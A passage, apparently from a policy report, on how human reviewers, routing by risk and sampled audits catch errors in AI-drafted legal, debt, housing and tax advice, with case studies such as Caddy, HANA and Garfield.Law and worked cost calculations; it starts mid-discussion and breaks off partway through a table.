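The reviewer may approve the draft, edit it, reject it or ask for more facts. Designers can easily forget the last option. A reviewer who suspects a missing fact but can only approve or reject the draft must either let through a doubtful answer or discard one that may be right. A reviewer who edits the draft can also introduce a mistake, and there may be nobody to check the edit.

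The service should then record the facts, the sources as they stood that day, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final answer. It can use this record to see which kinds of question produce poor drafts and to find everyone who received the same mistake. Uber failed to produce this kind of evidence in Amsterdam.

When an adviser gives the answer by phone, the client can correct a wrong assumption that the reviewer missed, such as that they rent from the council. But the adviser may leave out an important condition when paraphrasing. Text sent straight to the consumer keeps the wording the reviewer approved, but no adviser is there to notice if the consumer is confused.

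### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Caddy is an AI assistant that drafts guidance for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales. The advisers use it when helping members of the public, who do not use it themselves. The Citizens Advice group of offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reported that it was introduced at two centres in Greater Manchester in 2024.

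Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* sets out the original rules for Caddy: clients always speak to a human, a supervisor reviews every AI response, Caddy uses only approved sources, and advisers know when information comes from AI. When an adviser types in a question, Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, then drafts a reply with links. The supervisor can edit the draft before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. According to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments.

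A supervisor who wants another fact from the client has to reject the draft and explain why, so that the adviser can go back and ask. Vague or incomplete questions produced worse answers in the pilot, so the team planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

In *Building Caddy*, a question-and-answer page from SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities, someone asked Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. Pearson called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard" against AI errors. The supervisor also has a regulatory purpose, because immigration advice requires accreditation and a supervisor who works within the organisation's accreditation validates Caddy's output. Caddy ran on Claude at the time, in March 2025, and this arrangement would also satisfy Anthropic's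 present rule as long as the supervisor is qualified in the subject.

The pilot lasted four to six weeks in six local offices. i.AI also ran a randomised controlled trial, comparing advisers who had Caddy with a control group who did not. An official project summary, *Caddy*, gives the initial results:

- 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision.
- Caddy generated a response, and a supervisor validated and returned it, in about four minutes.
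- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice.
- They were also 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's issue.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which draws on i.AI's own blog post, reports that these advisers were more likely to *say* they could resolve the issue. It also reports that the results came from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy.

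Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four (a 60% reduction, though it calls it 50%). Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News report, says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. These may be different measurements, since a quicker reply from a supervisor might not shorten the whole call by the same amount. All the accounts describe a large saving, and the four-minute response time includes the supervisor's check.

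The evidence for these results is thin. i.AI's *Site Map*, archived in September 2026, lists five evaluations of two other tools but none of Caddy. The short accounts of the trial leave out how many advisers took part, how i.AI assigned them to groups and how uncertain the estimates are. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) mentions that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use a tool under test. If that happened here, the trial probably understated Caddy's effect.

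By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. The page describes Caddy as a tool that "routes responses for human checks when needed", which is looser than the original rule that a supervisor must see every answer. In 2025 the team was considering letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that could go out without review, perhaps eventually through a chatbot for the public. The new wording may reflect such a change, but it doesn't specify which answers a supervisor still sees. Even without the supervisor, an adviser reads each answer before the client hears it, but this counts as full review only if the adviser knows enough to recognise a bad answer.

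### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

Stanford Law School's account treats the 80% approval rate as a measure of accuracy, with "correct answers 8 out of 10 times". But the rate also depends on the reviewer, and would be 100% if a supervisor approved everything without reading it. A supervisor may revise a correct answer because it is curt, or approve a wrong one because the mistake is hard to see. Automation bias also makes approval more likely.

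The relationship is simple to write down. If *e* is the share of answers with a material error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

The first term is the correct answers the reviewer approves, and the second is the errors the reviewer misses. Very different services can have the same approval rate. In every row of the table, which uses invented rates, the reviewer approves 800 of 1,000 answers.

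| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Answers with a material error | Errors among the 800 approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 5% | 231 | 69 |
| 30% | 5% | 600 | 420 |

In the first row, the model makes no mistakes and the reviewer rejects some correct answers. In the last, more than half of the approved answers are wrong. Nothing suggests that Caddy is near the last row, but the 80% figure alone cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would require someone other than the approving supervisor to check a sample of approved answers.

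Other public services have measured accuracy more directly. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who deal with American benefits such as Medicaid. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. The trial comes closer to what a client needs to know, because it measured the caseworkers and the chatbot together.

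### Debt letters reviewed by the adviser who took the call

National Debtline, a free British service run by the charity Money Advice Trust, sends clients a letter after each call to confirm the advice. The charity has tested using AI to write a personal letter from the call transcript and the client's record, instead of sending a generic automated one. The adviser who took the call reviews the draft. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports two pilots, each with 20 advisers, who answered four questions about every letter.

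| Adviser's finding | Pilot 1 (191 letters) | Pilot 2 (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter did not repeat the advice correctly | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something was missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something should not have been there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Language was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Refining the model between the pilots reduced wrong and unwanted content, but the share of letters with something missing did not change. These advisers could notice omissions because they had been on the call. A reviewer who had only the letter would have missed many of them.

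Advisers also rated letters overall, judging 48.1% fit to send, 44.6% fit after an edit of no more than two or three minutes, and 7.3% unsuitable even with a quick edit. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, presents similar figures as encouraging, and they are if an adviser reads every letter. But advisers found the advice wrongly repeated in far more letters than they rated unsuitable. At least one letter in ten must therefore have misreported the advice and still been rated fit to send, either as written or after a quick edit. An error that takes seconds to correct, such as the wrong amount for a monthly payment, may not be trivial.

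The adviser can judge well whether the letter matches the call, but not whether the advice was right. If they gave the client a wrong deadline, an accurate letter will repeat it, and they will probably approve the letter. Catching the error would take a second adviser. Joseph writes that outputs must always be reviewed, while the project's slides leave open how much human oversight a permanent service would have.

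### HANA and the New York tenants' helpline

The person who reviews answers from the Housing Access Navigator Assistant (HANA) is on the phone with the person who needs help. Johnson's *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch* describes how a Columbia Law School clinic he directed built HANA for the Legal Aid Society's housing helpline in New York. The helpline serves tenants without full legal representation, many of them facing eviction. Its 15 paralegals and three supervising attorneys took about 17,000 calls in a year. Calls averaged more than 45 minutes, partly because staff had to consult a 180-page manual and message supervisors while the tenant waited.

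The paralegal types the caller's problem into HANA without names or other identifying details. HANA answers only from material that the Legal Aid Society has written or approved. It lists the relevant legal issues, then gives advice in under 100 words. The home page has an instruction for paralegals to exercise independent judgement before passing anything on. HANA also checks the problem against a list of sensitive topics, such as disability, on which a paralegal must consult an attorney first. A paralegal therefore reviews every answer, but an attorney's review of a case involving disability depends on the paralegal having discovered the disability and typed it in. Housing experts review the tool's accuracy every week.

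The paralegal's main advantage is the ability to ask another question. In one of Johnson's examples, a caller asks whether the landlord can evict them for keeping a dog. HANA explains the city's general pet law correctly, but the caller turns out to live in public housing, where different rules apply. Tenants there may keep one registered dog under 25 pounds, and some breeds are banned. Caddy's supervisor could not have discovered this without sending the adviser back to the client.

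By the time Johnson wrote, paralegals had used HANA to help more than 1,200 callers, and calls were about 30% shorter in testing. About a third of callers now receive a written summary in their preferred language, after a team member who speaks that language checks the translation. Johnson gives no figure for how often HANA was wrong or how often paralegals corrected it, and he was the clinic's director, not an outside evaluator.

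### Tax returns reviewed by a credentialed preparer

Commercial tax services sell review as part of the product. FlyFin, an American service for freelancers, uses software to search a customer's transactions for deductible expenses, and a state-licensed certified public accountant handles the return before it goes to the tax authority. US law requires a paid preparer to sign the return, and the Internal Revenue Service can penalise the preparer for taking an unreasonable position on it.

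The accountant can check whether a category of expense is deductible and whether the totals make sense. But the accountant can't tell from the transactions that the customer uses the new laptop mostly for games, or was paid in cash for a job in March. US practice rules generally let an accountant rely in good faith on what a client supplies, but require reasonable inquiries when the information looks incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. Tidy records may look complete even when one source of income is missing. For some tax credits, such as the one for low-paid workers, preparers must also complete a checklist on the client's eligibility.

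Tax companies often advertise accuracy guarantees, promising to pay any penalties and interest caused by their own mistakes. A guarantee helps compensate customers, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer catches. The tax authority may never notice a missed deduction, and a customer who doesn't know they overpaid has no reason to complain.

### What full review costs and saves

In the worked example, reviewers read all 10,000 answers each week. At six minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, the work of at least 25 full-time reviewers, and costs $50,000. They stop 210 of the 300 errors, preventing $84,000 of loss. The other 90 reach consumers and cost them $36,000. Society is $34,000 a week better off, but the service provider pays the $50,000 while consumers avoid the $84,000 loss. A provider that never has to compensate anyone would save money by dropping the review.

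Reviewers also wrongly reject or change 5% of the 9,700 correct answers, or 485 a week, which is more than twice the number of errors they stop. Many of the affected consumers may only wait longer, but some will receive a worse answer than the one the model first wrote. If each of these mistakes cost the consumer $70 on average, the $34,000 gain would disappear.

The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. When reviewers catch 70% of errors and each error costs $400, a $5 review saves more than it costs only if more than about 1.8% of answers contain a material error. The example assumes 3%. A more accurate model could therefore make full review poor value for routine questions, unless the remaining errors are unusually expensive.

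### Access and protection

The main objection to compulsory full review is that it may leave people with no help at all, because free advice is already scarce. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), published by AdviceUK, the UK's largest network of free advice services, reports a survey of 3,014 people. Of those who had sought free advice, 31% could not get it, were still waiting, or had waited more than a month for at least one problem. In a separate survey, 51% of the 188 member organisations that answered had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. Johnson reports that in New York only 42% of eligible tenants had a lawyer in eviction cases, although 89% of households with one kept stable housing. Software can answer everyone who asks, but if a scarce professional must review each answer first, people will face the same queue as before.

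Suppose each answer in the worked example is worth $50 to the average consumer before any loss from errors, and the provider charges $5 per answer for review. Without review, errors cost $12 per answer, leaving a benefit of $38. With review, errors cost $3.60, leaving a benefit of $41.40 after the fee. Consumers who stay gain $3.40 per answer on average, while those who leave because of the fee and find no other help lose $38. If more than about 8% of consumers leave in this way, consumers as a group are worse off.

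The reply is that people with no other adviser also bear the unreviewed errors. They have nobody to give a second opinion, and often no savings to absorb a loss. If each error costs $4,000 instead of $400, unreviewed errors cost $120 per answer, and the average consumer would do better with no answer. Review cuts that loss to $36, leaving the consumer $9 ahead after the fee. But a good answer on a serious problem may also be worth far more than $50, in which case the access objection regains much of its force.

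Public opinion partly supports both sides. In the AdviceUK survey, 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. When asked what they would do if an AI tool contradicted a free advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the tool. But the survey covered adults in general, and someone an agency has just turned away may choose differently. Of those surveyed, 35% had already used an AI tool for help with a problem such as money, benefits or housing.

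That last figure weakens the case for requiring full review only for specialist services, because a strict rule for a charity could move people to general chatbots with fewer safeguards. This is a reason to consider both kinds of service together, but it does not make the charity's errors any less harmful.

Review does not always reduce access. It adds work when a chatbot would otherwise answer by itself, but at Citizens Advice and the Legal Aid Society, people were already answering every question, and the AI made them faster. If HANA's 30% time saving held for all of the helpline's 17,000 annual calls, the same staff hours would cover about 7,300 more calls, with a paralegal still checking every answer.

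## Reviewing only some answers by routing and sampling

Caddy began with a supervisor checking every answer, and the government team behind it now describes a tool that sends answers to a person "when needed". A service that makes this change needs routed review, which means deciding in advance which answers a person should check. It also needs sampled review, which means checking some of the remaining answers to find errors the routing missed.

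### Routing by topic, stakes and likely error

The simplest router is a list of topics. A service might send every answer about eviction, limitation periods or pension transfers to a qualified person, however confident the answer appears. A limitation period is the time allowed by law for bringing a claim, and anyone who misses it usually loses the right to sue. For an unpaid invoice it is normally six years in England and Wales but five in Scotland. People who transfer out of a pension that guarantees an income for life usually can't go back, and UK law requires them to take regulated advice first if the pension is worth more than £30,000.

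Topic lists are easy to explain and audit, but they only work if the software detects the topic. A tenant may write that the landlord wants the flat back by Friday without using the word "eviction". The list of sensitive topics used by HANA, the New York helpline's assistant, has the same weakness. Lists can also send simple questions to a solicitor unnecessarily, such as what "limitation period" means.

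Sorting by stakes can separate answers on the same topic. Rafael Patron, who heads the scientific committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, argues in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) that firms should sort AI-assisted work by the consequences of an error, because supervision that tries to re-examine everything will collapse. He treats covering letters and chronologies as low-stakes, and work in which AI has shaped the legal reasoning, such as a note on whether a client should bring a claim, as high-stakes. Supervisors in his scheme still read the routine drafts, but less closely, whereas a consumer service that routes answers sends some out without a reviewer reading them.

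Whether a mistake can be undone matters as well as how much the consumer could lose. A tenant can correct a poor draft letter before posting it, but can't undo handing back the keys. A service could therefore give explanations without review, but hold the conversation for review once the consumer asks it to send or file something.

A service needs a separate estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, because the topic and stakes don't show that. The estimate might come from the model's own confidence, from a second model that checks the first, or from warning signs such as conflicting sources or a missing date.

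### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an answer contains a material error, *h* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of review. Reviewing the answer prevents an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *L*, so it is worth doing when:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*h* × *L*)

In the worked example, the threshold is $5 ÷ (0.7 × $400), or about 1.8%. We used it earlier to decide whether full review was worth the cost for a whole service. A service can also apply it to each answer, with a lower threshold when more is at stake, so that reviewers spend their hours where they prevent the most loss.

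| Loss from an error | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $50 | 14% |
| $400 | 1.8% |
| $4,000 | 0.18% |
| $40,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The last row shows why services still use topic rules alongside more sophisticated methods. To show that its error rate on a topic is below 1 in 5,600, a service would have to check nearly 17,000 answers and find no errors (the calculation is given below), so it is easier to review every answer on that topic.

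The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do by changing correct answers. If they change 5% of correct answers and each change costs the consumer $70, the threshold in the example rises from 1.8% to about 3%.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it. His 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described how errors fall as rejections rise. If a rejection costs *c*, an error costs *L* and a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should reject a character whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds *c* ÷ *L*. With the example's figures, this threshold is 1.25%. The threshold for review is higher because a reviewer who catches only 70% of errors prevents less loss for the same $5.

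Chow's rule treats every refusal alike, whoever handles the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) presents a method called learning to defer, which trains the system on how the human decision-maker performs as well as on the right answers. The system then passes on the cases that the person handles better than it does, which may not be the hardest ones for the system.

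For advice, this means *h* should vary from answer to answer. Suppose one draft has a 5% chance of error, but the error would be a missing fact that the reviewer can't see, so the catch rate is only 10%. Reviewing it prevents an expected loss of $2 and costs $5. Another draft has a 3% chance of containing an old tax threshold, which a tax specialist would catch 95% of the time. Reviewing that draft prevents an expected loss of $11.40, so it is the better use of the reviewer's time even though the draft is less likely to be wrong. For the first draft, the service would do more good by asking the consumer another question.

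### How well a model's confidence predicts its errors

Software can get a confidence score from a language model by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, prompting it for a confidence percentage, or repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the last method by grouping answers that mean the same thing. On average, their method gave a random wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a random right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

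A signal of that quality is useful but would miss many errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 180 of the example's 300 errors would be among the 2,000 most uncertain answers. The calculation below assumes 225, which would require a signal that ranks the pair correctly about 87% of the time.

A router also needs confidence scores that are accurate at the top of the scale, because the 1.8% threshold separates answers that are 98% likely to be right from those that are 99% likely. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models asked for a percentage mostly gave round figures between 80% and 100%. Such scores can rank answers roughly but are too coarse to separate 98% from 99%.

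Accuracy and caution do not always improve together. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that standard tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". In OpenAI's own comparison on short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. It would be far easier to build a router around GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

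The results are less encouraging for the faults that matter most in advice. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should not have answered directly, including some with missing details or false premises. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at withholding an answer. The tenant who never mentions deposit protection leaves out a detail of this kind, and the saver who asks about a £25,000 ISA allowance starts from a false premise.

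There is less evidence from law and finance. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested models on questions about US federal court cases and found them prone to overconfidence, particularly on harder tasks. *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used a language model to translate each tax case into a form that a fixed-rule solver could compute. This can help a router because the solver fails visibly on cases it cannot process. But if the model translates the facts wrongly, the solver will still compute the wrong tax.

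Developers have since replaced the models in most of these tests. A service has to compare scores with checked answers in its own field and repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model.

### Confident mistakes

Whatever the threshold, routing by confidence misses mistakes that the model makes every time, because its answers agree, the score is high and no reviewer sees them. For example, a model asked ten times about the tenant's cleaning charge may leave out deposit protection in every answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover consistent errors.

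The wording of an AI draft doesn't show where it might be wrong either. Patron points out that hedged sentences or thin paragraphs in a junior lawyer's note usually show where the author was unsure, while an AI draft reads as finished. Checking that the cited cases exist catches only the most basic errors, because an analysis can cite real cases and still apply the wrong legal test.

Fixed checks on the facts can find some of these answers. The software can hold every deposit answer for which the record doesn't show whether the landlord protected the money, and ask the tenant before involving a reviewer. It can use ordinary code to calculate deadlines from dates. A service can also plant known errors in test conversations and count how many its router flags. These measures only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of, so sampling has to find the rest.

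### Routing in the worked example

Suppose the router flags 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly answers, and these include 225 of the 300 material errors. Then just over 11% of the flagged answers are materially wrong, compared with 0.94% of the other 8,000.

| | No review | Routed review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
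| Errors stopped | 0 | 158 | 210 |
| Errors reaching consumers | 300 | 142 | 90 |
| Consumers' losses | $120,000 | $57,000 | $36,000 |
| Losses plus cost of review | $120,000 | $67,000 | $86,000 |

Routing gives three-quarters of the benefit of full review for a fifth of the cost. Reviewers also wrongly reject or change only about 89 correct answers, down from 485. Reviewing the other 8,000 answers would cost a further $40,000 and stop about 52 more errors, at roughly $760 each. That is worth paying only if the average loss from an error exceeds about $760, and here it is $400.

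That margin is narrow. The calculation assumes that errors the router misses cost the same as those it flags, but an answer that confidently leaves something out may well cost more than one with a visible mistake, because nothing prompts the consumer to question it. If the missed errors cost $800 each, full review would again be worth its price. Better reviewers would not have stopped 75 of the 142 errors that still reach consumers, because no reviewer saw them.

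Routing can also change how consumers behave. If flagged answers wait in a queue for review, some people will reword their question until they get an instant reply.

### Losses that money does not repair

Setting the threshold requires estimating the loss in dollars, and some losses are hard to express that way. A wrongly evicted tenant may get compensation months later, after someone else has moved into the flat and the tenant's children have changed schools.

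One response is to infer the price a service already puts on the harm from what it chooses not to review. If it declines to spend $5 reviewing an answer with a 0.1% chance of error, it is valuing the loss at less than about $7,100, which few providers would defend when a family could lose its home.

The alternative is to exempt such topics from the calculation and review every answer on them. If 500 of the 8,000 unflagged answers concerned eviction, this would cost $2,500 a week and, at the average error rate, stop about three errors, which seems a reasonable price. But the delay could harm a tenant who has a hearing the next morning and can't wait for a reviewer. The service can immediately give general information, such as how to reach an emergency adviser and why to attend the hearing, and hold back only the tailored advice for review.

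### Sampling the answers nobody reviewed

Suppose a share *q* of the unflagged answers contain a material error, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each answer drawn is sound with probability 1 − *q*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 answers contain no errors, the service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 8,000 answers a week, that still allows up to about 80 errors a week.

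In the example, there are 75 errors a week. A weekly random sample of 300 answers would miss all of them about 6% of the time. Auditors also overlook errors, and if they catch only 70%, the sample will look clean about 14% of the time. The upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample then rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or 114 errors a week. At $5 an answer, the audit costs $1,500 a week.

A random sample also provides little information about rare topics. If 100 of the 8,000 answers concern eviction, a sample of 300 will include about four of them. Auditors can correct this by drawing more from the risky groups, as long as they then weight the results by group size. For example, if they find three errors in 150 of the 1,000 housing answers and one error in 150 of the other 7,000, they would estimate 20 errors in the first group and 47 in the second, or 67 in all. Scaling up the four errors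 in 300 answers without weighting would give 107.

Part of the sample must stay random, because an auditor who examines only the answers that the router scored as risky will miss errors in the answers it wrongly scored as safe. Auditors who wait for public evidence of errors will also miss some. Patron cites databases of 81 court cases in the UK and 2,149 worldwide in which AI is confirmed or suspected to have made up material, and notes that none of them include analysis that is plausible and properly cited but wrong.

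### When to return to full review

Mills expects staff in more automated financial firms to monitor outcomes and step in when systems leave agreed limits. For advice services, a change in the law, a new model version, a new topic or a single error that could have led to someone losing their home is enough reason to review every affected answer for a time, even without statistical evidence of a problem.

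The audit can also raise false alarms or miss a rise in errors. In the example, auditors who catch 70% of errors would expect to find about two in each weekly sample of 300. If the service returned to full review whenever they found five or more, chance alone would cause a false alarm about one week in 20. If the error rate among unflagged answers tripled, the auditors would find five or more in about 70% of weeks. A lower trigger would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

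A service should also need evidence before it stops reviewing every answer on a topic. If its checkers catch 70% of errors, they must review about 240 consecutive answers without finding one to show with 95% confidence that the topic's error rate is below the 1.8% threshold. Where an error would cost $4,000, they must review about 2,400. Services can therefore justify sampling for common, low-stakes questions within weeks, but may never collect enough answers to justify it for rare and serious ones.

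### Finding the people who received bad advice

When an auditor finds an error, there are usually others. If auditors review a random sample of 300 from a week's 8,000 answers, each error they find represents about 27 in the full set, or more if they miss some. Correcting only the sampled answer would leave the other affected consumers relying on bad advice.

The service can find affected consumers by searching its records for the same source page, rule or combination of facts. A wrong tax threshold is easy to trace this way, but a question the AI failed to ask is harder because the missing fact doesn't appear in the affected conversations. Staff may have to contact every tenant who asked about a deposit that month. The message should explain what was wrong, what to do now and by what date.

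The audit has to find errors before the shortest deadline in the subject area passes. If a tenant has 14 days to respond to a claim, a monthly sample will find many errors too late. To correct an error, the service also needs the consumer's contact details and a record of the conversation, which an anonymous chatbot may not keep. Data protection law limits how long the service may hold this data, but the retention period should at least cover the time needed to audit answers and correct errors.

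### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, the AI-based debt-recovery firm, planned from the start to move from full review to sampling. A user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the software checks whether the claim is in time and whether the debtor appears solvent, then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. It can then issue a claim, answer a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

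The SRA took eight months to authorise Garfield Law. It banned the system from proposing case law, required the client to approve each step, and sought assurance that the firm had processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest. It also required closer oversight of claims during the launch phase and insurance to protect clients. A case study in the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* adds that the regulator agreed arrangements for monitoring the service in operation. By August 2025 these included quarterly meetings, according to the founders' interview in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*.

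Banning case law works like a topic rule without a reviewer, since the software stays out of an area where its errors would be frequent and serious. Ordinary code handles much of the remaining risk. The founders, the solicitor Philip Young and the physicist Daniel Long, explain in the interview that fixed rules control what the language models may do. These rules, rather than a model, apply the £10,000 limit on small claims and the limitation period. The team spends more time testing than building. In some tests, Garfield also simulates a user, who may or may not have a valid debt.

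At launch, Young told Legal IT Insider (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*) that he was checking every output before it went out and would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". The Law Gazette observed that his personal checks would not be viable if the system took off. A £2 charge would pay for only 32 seconds of review at £225 an hour, the rate for the supervised trainee in a comparison described below.

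When Young discussed the 2025 Mazur ruling in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said a qualified solicitor, at that time himself, still checked each document before it was sent. The ruling held that people without authorisation may only support an authorised person in conducting litigation. Young said he would recruit more solicitors if the volume became too great, and that automated checks would add to human oversight. He also said that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution, and that defended claims, perhaps 2% to 5% of cases, take the most checking. Given those figures, a solicitor could read every document in a defended claim but only a sample of the reminders.

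Accounts differ on whether a lawyer reviewed the work before the firm's first trial victory, on 14 May 2026. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw it. This conflicts with Young's earlier description of his checks, and Legal Futures reports only that the client used Garfield for all the legal work before trial. By the time of the victory, the firm said, users had started more than 600 claims and it had recovered or resolved over £500,000. None of these accounts mentions a switch to sampling or how often Young corrected a document. His correction rate would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether to switch. If he had read 600 letters and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.5%, assuming he missed none.

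One small comparison suggests that reviewers should look for omissions. For a Channel 4 documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and charged £1,080 including VAT, while Garfield took under ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which was which, preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information, and said Garfield's would leave the judge with "quite a few questions". The builder said he would choose the AI at that price.

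Garfield is limited evidence about consumer advice because it mainly serves businesses recovering debts. Its early users ranged from sole traders to large companies and included law firms, 60% of which were chasing their own unpaid bills, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. A creditor has the invoice and knows whether it has been paid, whereas a tenant asking about eviction often doesn't know which facts matter. In some Garfield cases the consumer is the debtor, who receives the letter without having approved anything, so an audit should count errors that harm either the debtor or the client.

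The SRA's present position leaves room for sampling. Its warning notice to the profession, *Misuse of AI* (2026), calls for effective supervision and a "proportionate, risk-based approach" but does not specify how much of the work a solicitor must read. It is stricter about court papers, where lawyers must be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant. Other firms will also have to decide how much work to review. Conclusive Legal opened in November 2026 with fixed-price litigation, which Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) describes as AI-powered but "human first".

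### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah tried risk-based oversight of whole providers. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved organisations could offer legal services that the state's rules would otherwise forbid, including advice from people or software without a law licence. The regulator compared the risk of each service with the harm its customers already faced. On that basis, the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation (2020) rated the risk from the company 1Law as moderate. This comparison is fair when customers would otherwise get no help, but regulators could also use it to excuse a poor service because its customers had nothing better.

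The sandbox also placed providers in three tiers of innovation, which determined how often they had to report. In the high tier, lawyers had little or no involvement. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 51 authorised providers in January 2024, 37 in the low tier and 14 in the moderate tier. Together they had delivered 76,216 services. The only provider ever authorised in the high tier withdrew without launching, so Utah's record contains no evidence on legal services that run without lawyers.

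Its record on complaints is also hard to interpret. A draft report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) found that complaints among moderate-tier providers were very rare relative to the number of services, but cautions that the data were limited and that traditional law firms report nothing comparable. As with missed tax deductions, clients can complain only about errors they notice, whereas a random audit can also find errors they miss. If 1% of the 76,216 services had contained a material error and one affected client in 20 had complained, there would have been about 760 errors and only 38 complaints.

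Utah planned audits, but they proved labour-intensive. For most of the time it ran, the sandbox had two full-time staff and a volunteer board that met monthly, and it brought in no technology experts or specialists in the relevant areas of law. The working group advises other states to design their data collection before launch and to hire more people.

For Utah, the group proposes to exempt legal software from the ban on unlicensed practice of law if it carries prominent warnings that it is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that what users tell it is not confidential. Texas already has an exemption based on a disclaimer. Colorado instead promises not to prosecute providers that meet several conditions, including supervision by a lawyer or other quality oversight. The Utah draft leaves open whether to add a similar oversight requirement, without which no one would have to check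 even a sample of the answers.

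## The consumer's own approval and the right to reach a person

When nobody at the service provider reads an answer, the consumer is the last person who can stop a mistake. Some services ask the consumer to approve each document, payment or filing, or to set limits in advance for a software agent that acts on their behalf. Others give automated answers and let the consumer ask for a person. Both designs cost the provider little, but they work only if the consumer notices that something may be wrong.

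### What an approval screen needs to show

Suppose a saver has £30,000 in a cash ISA paying 3.5%. An assistant finds another paying 4.5% and shows the message "Move £30,000 to earn £300 more a year?" above a button. The figures are right. But if the software withdraws the money and pays it into the new account, instead of using the official ISA transfer process, it counts as new money under the tax rules. The first £20,000 uses up the saver's whole allowance for the year, and the other £10,000 loses its tax-free status. The saver approved the move without being told about these tax consequences.

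| Element | What the screen could show for this move |
|---|---|
| Facts relied on | The money is in a cash ISA. The assistant does not know whether the current provider charges for leaving early. |
| Consequence | £300 more interest a year. The money stays in an ISA because the new provider will request a transfer. |
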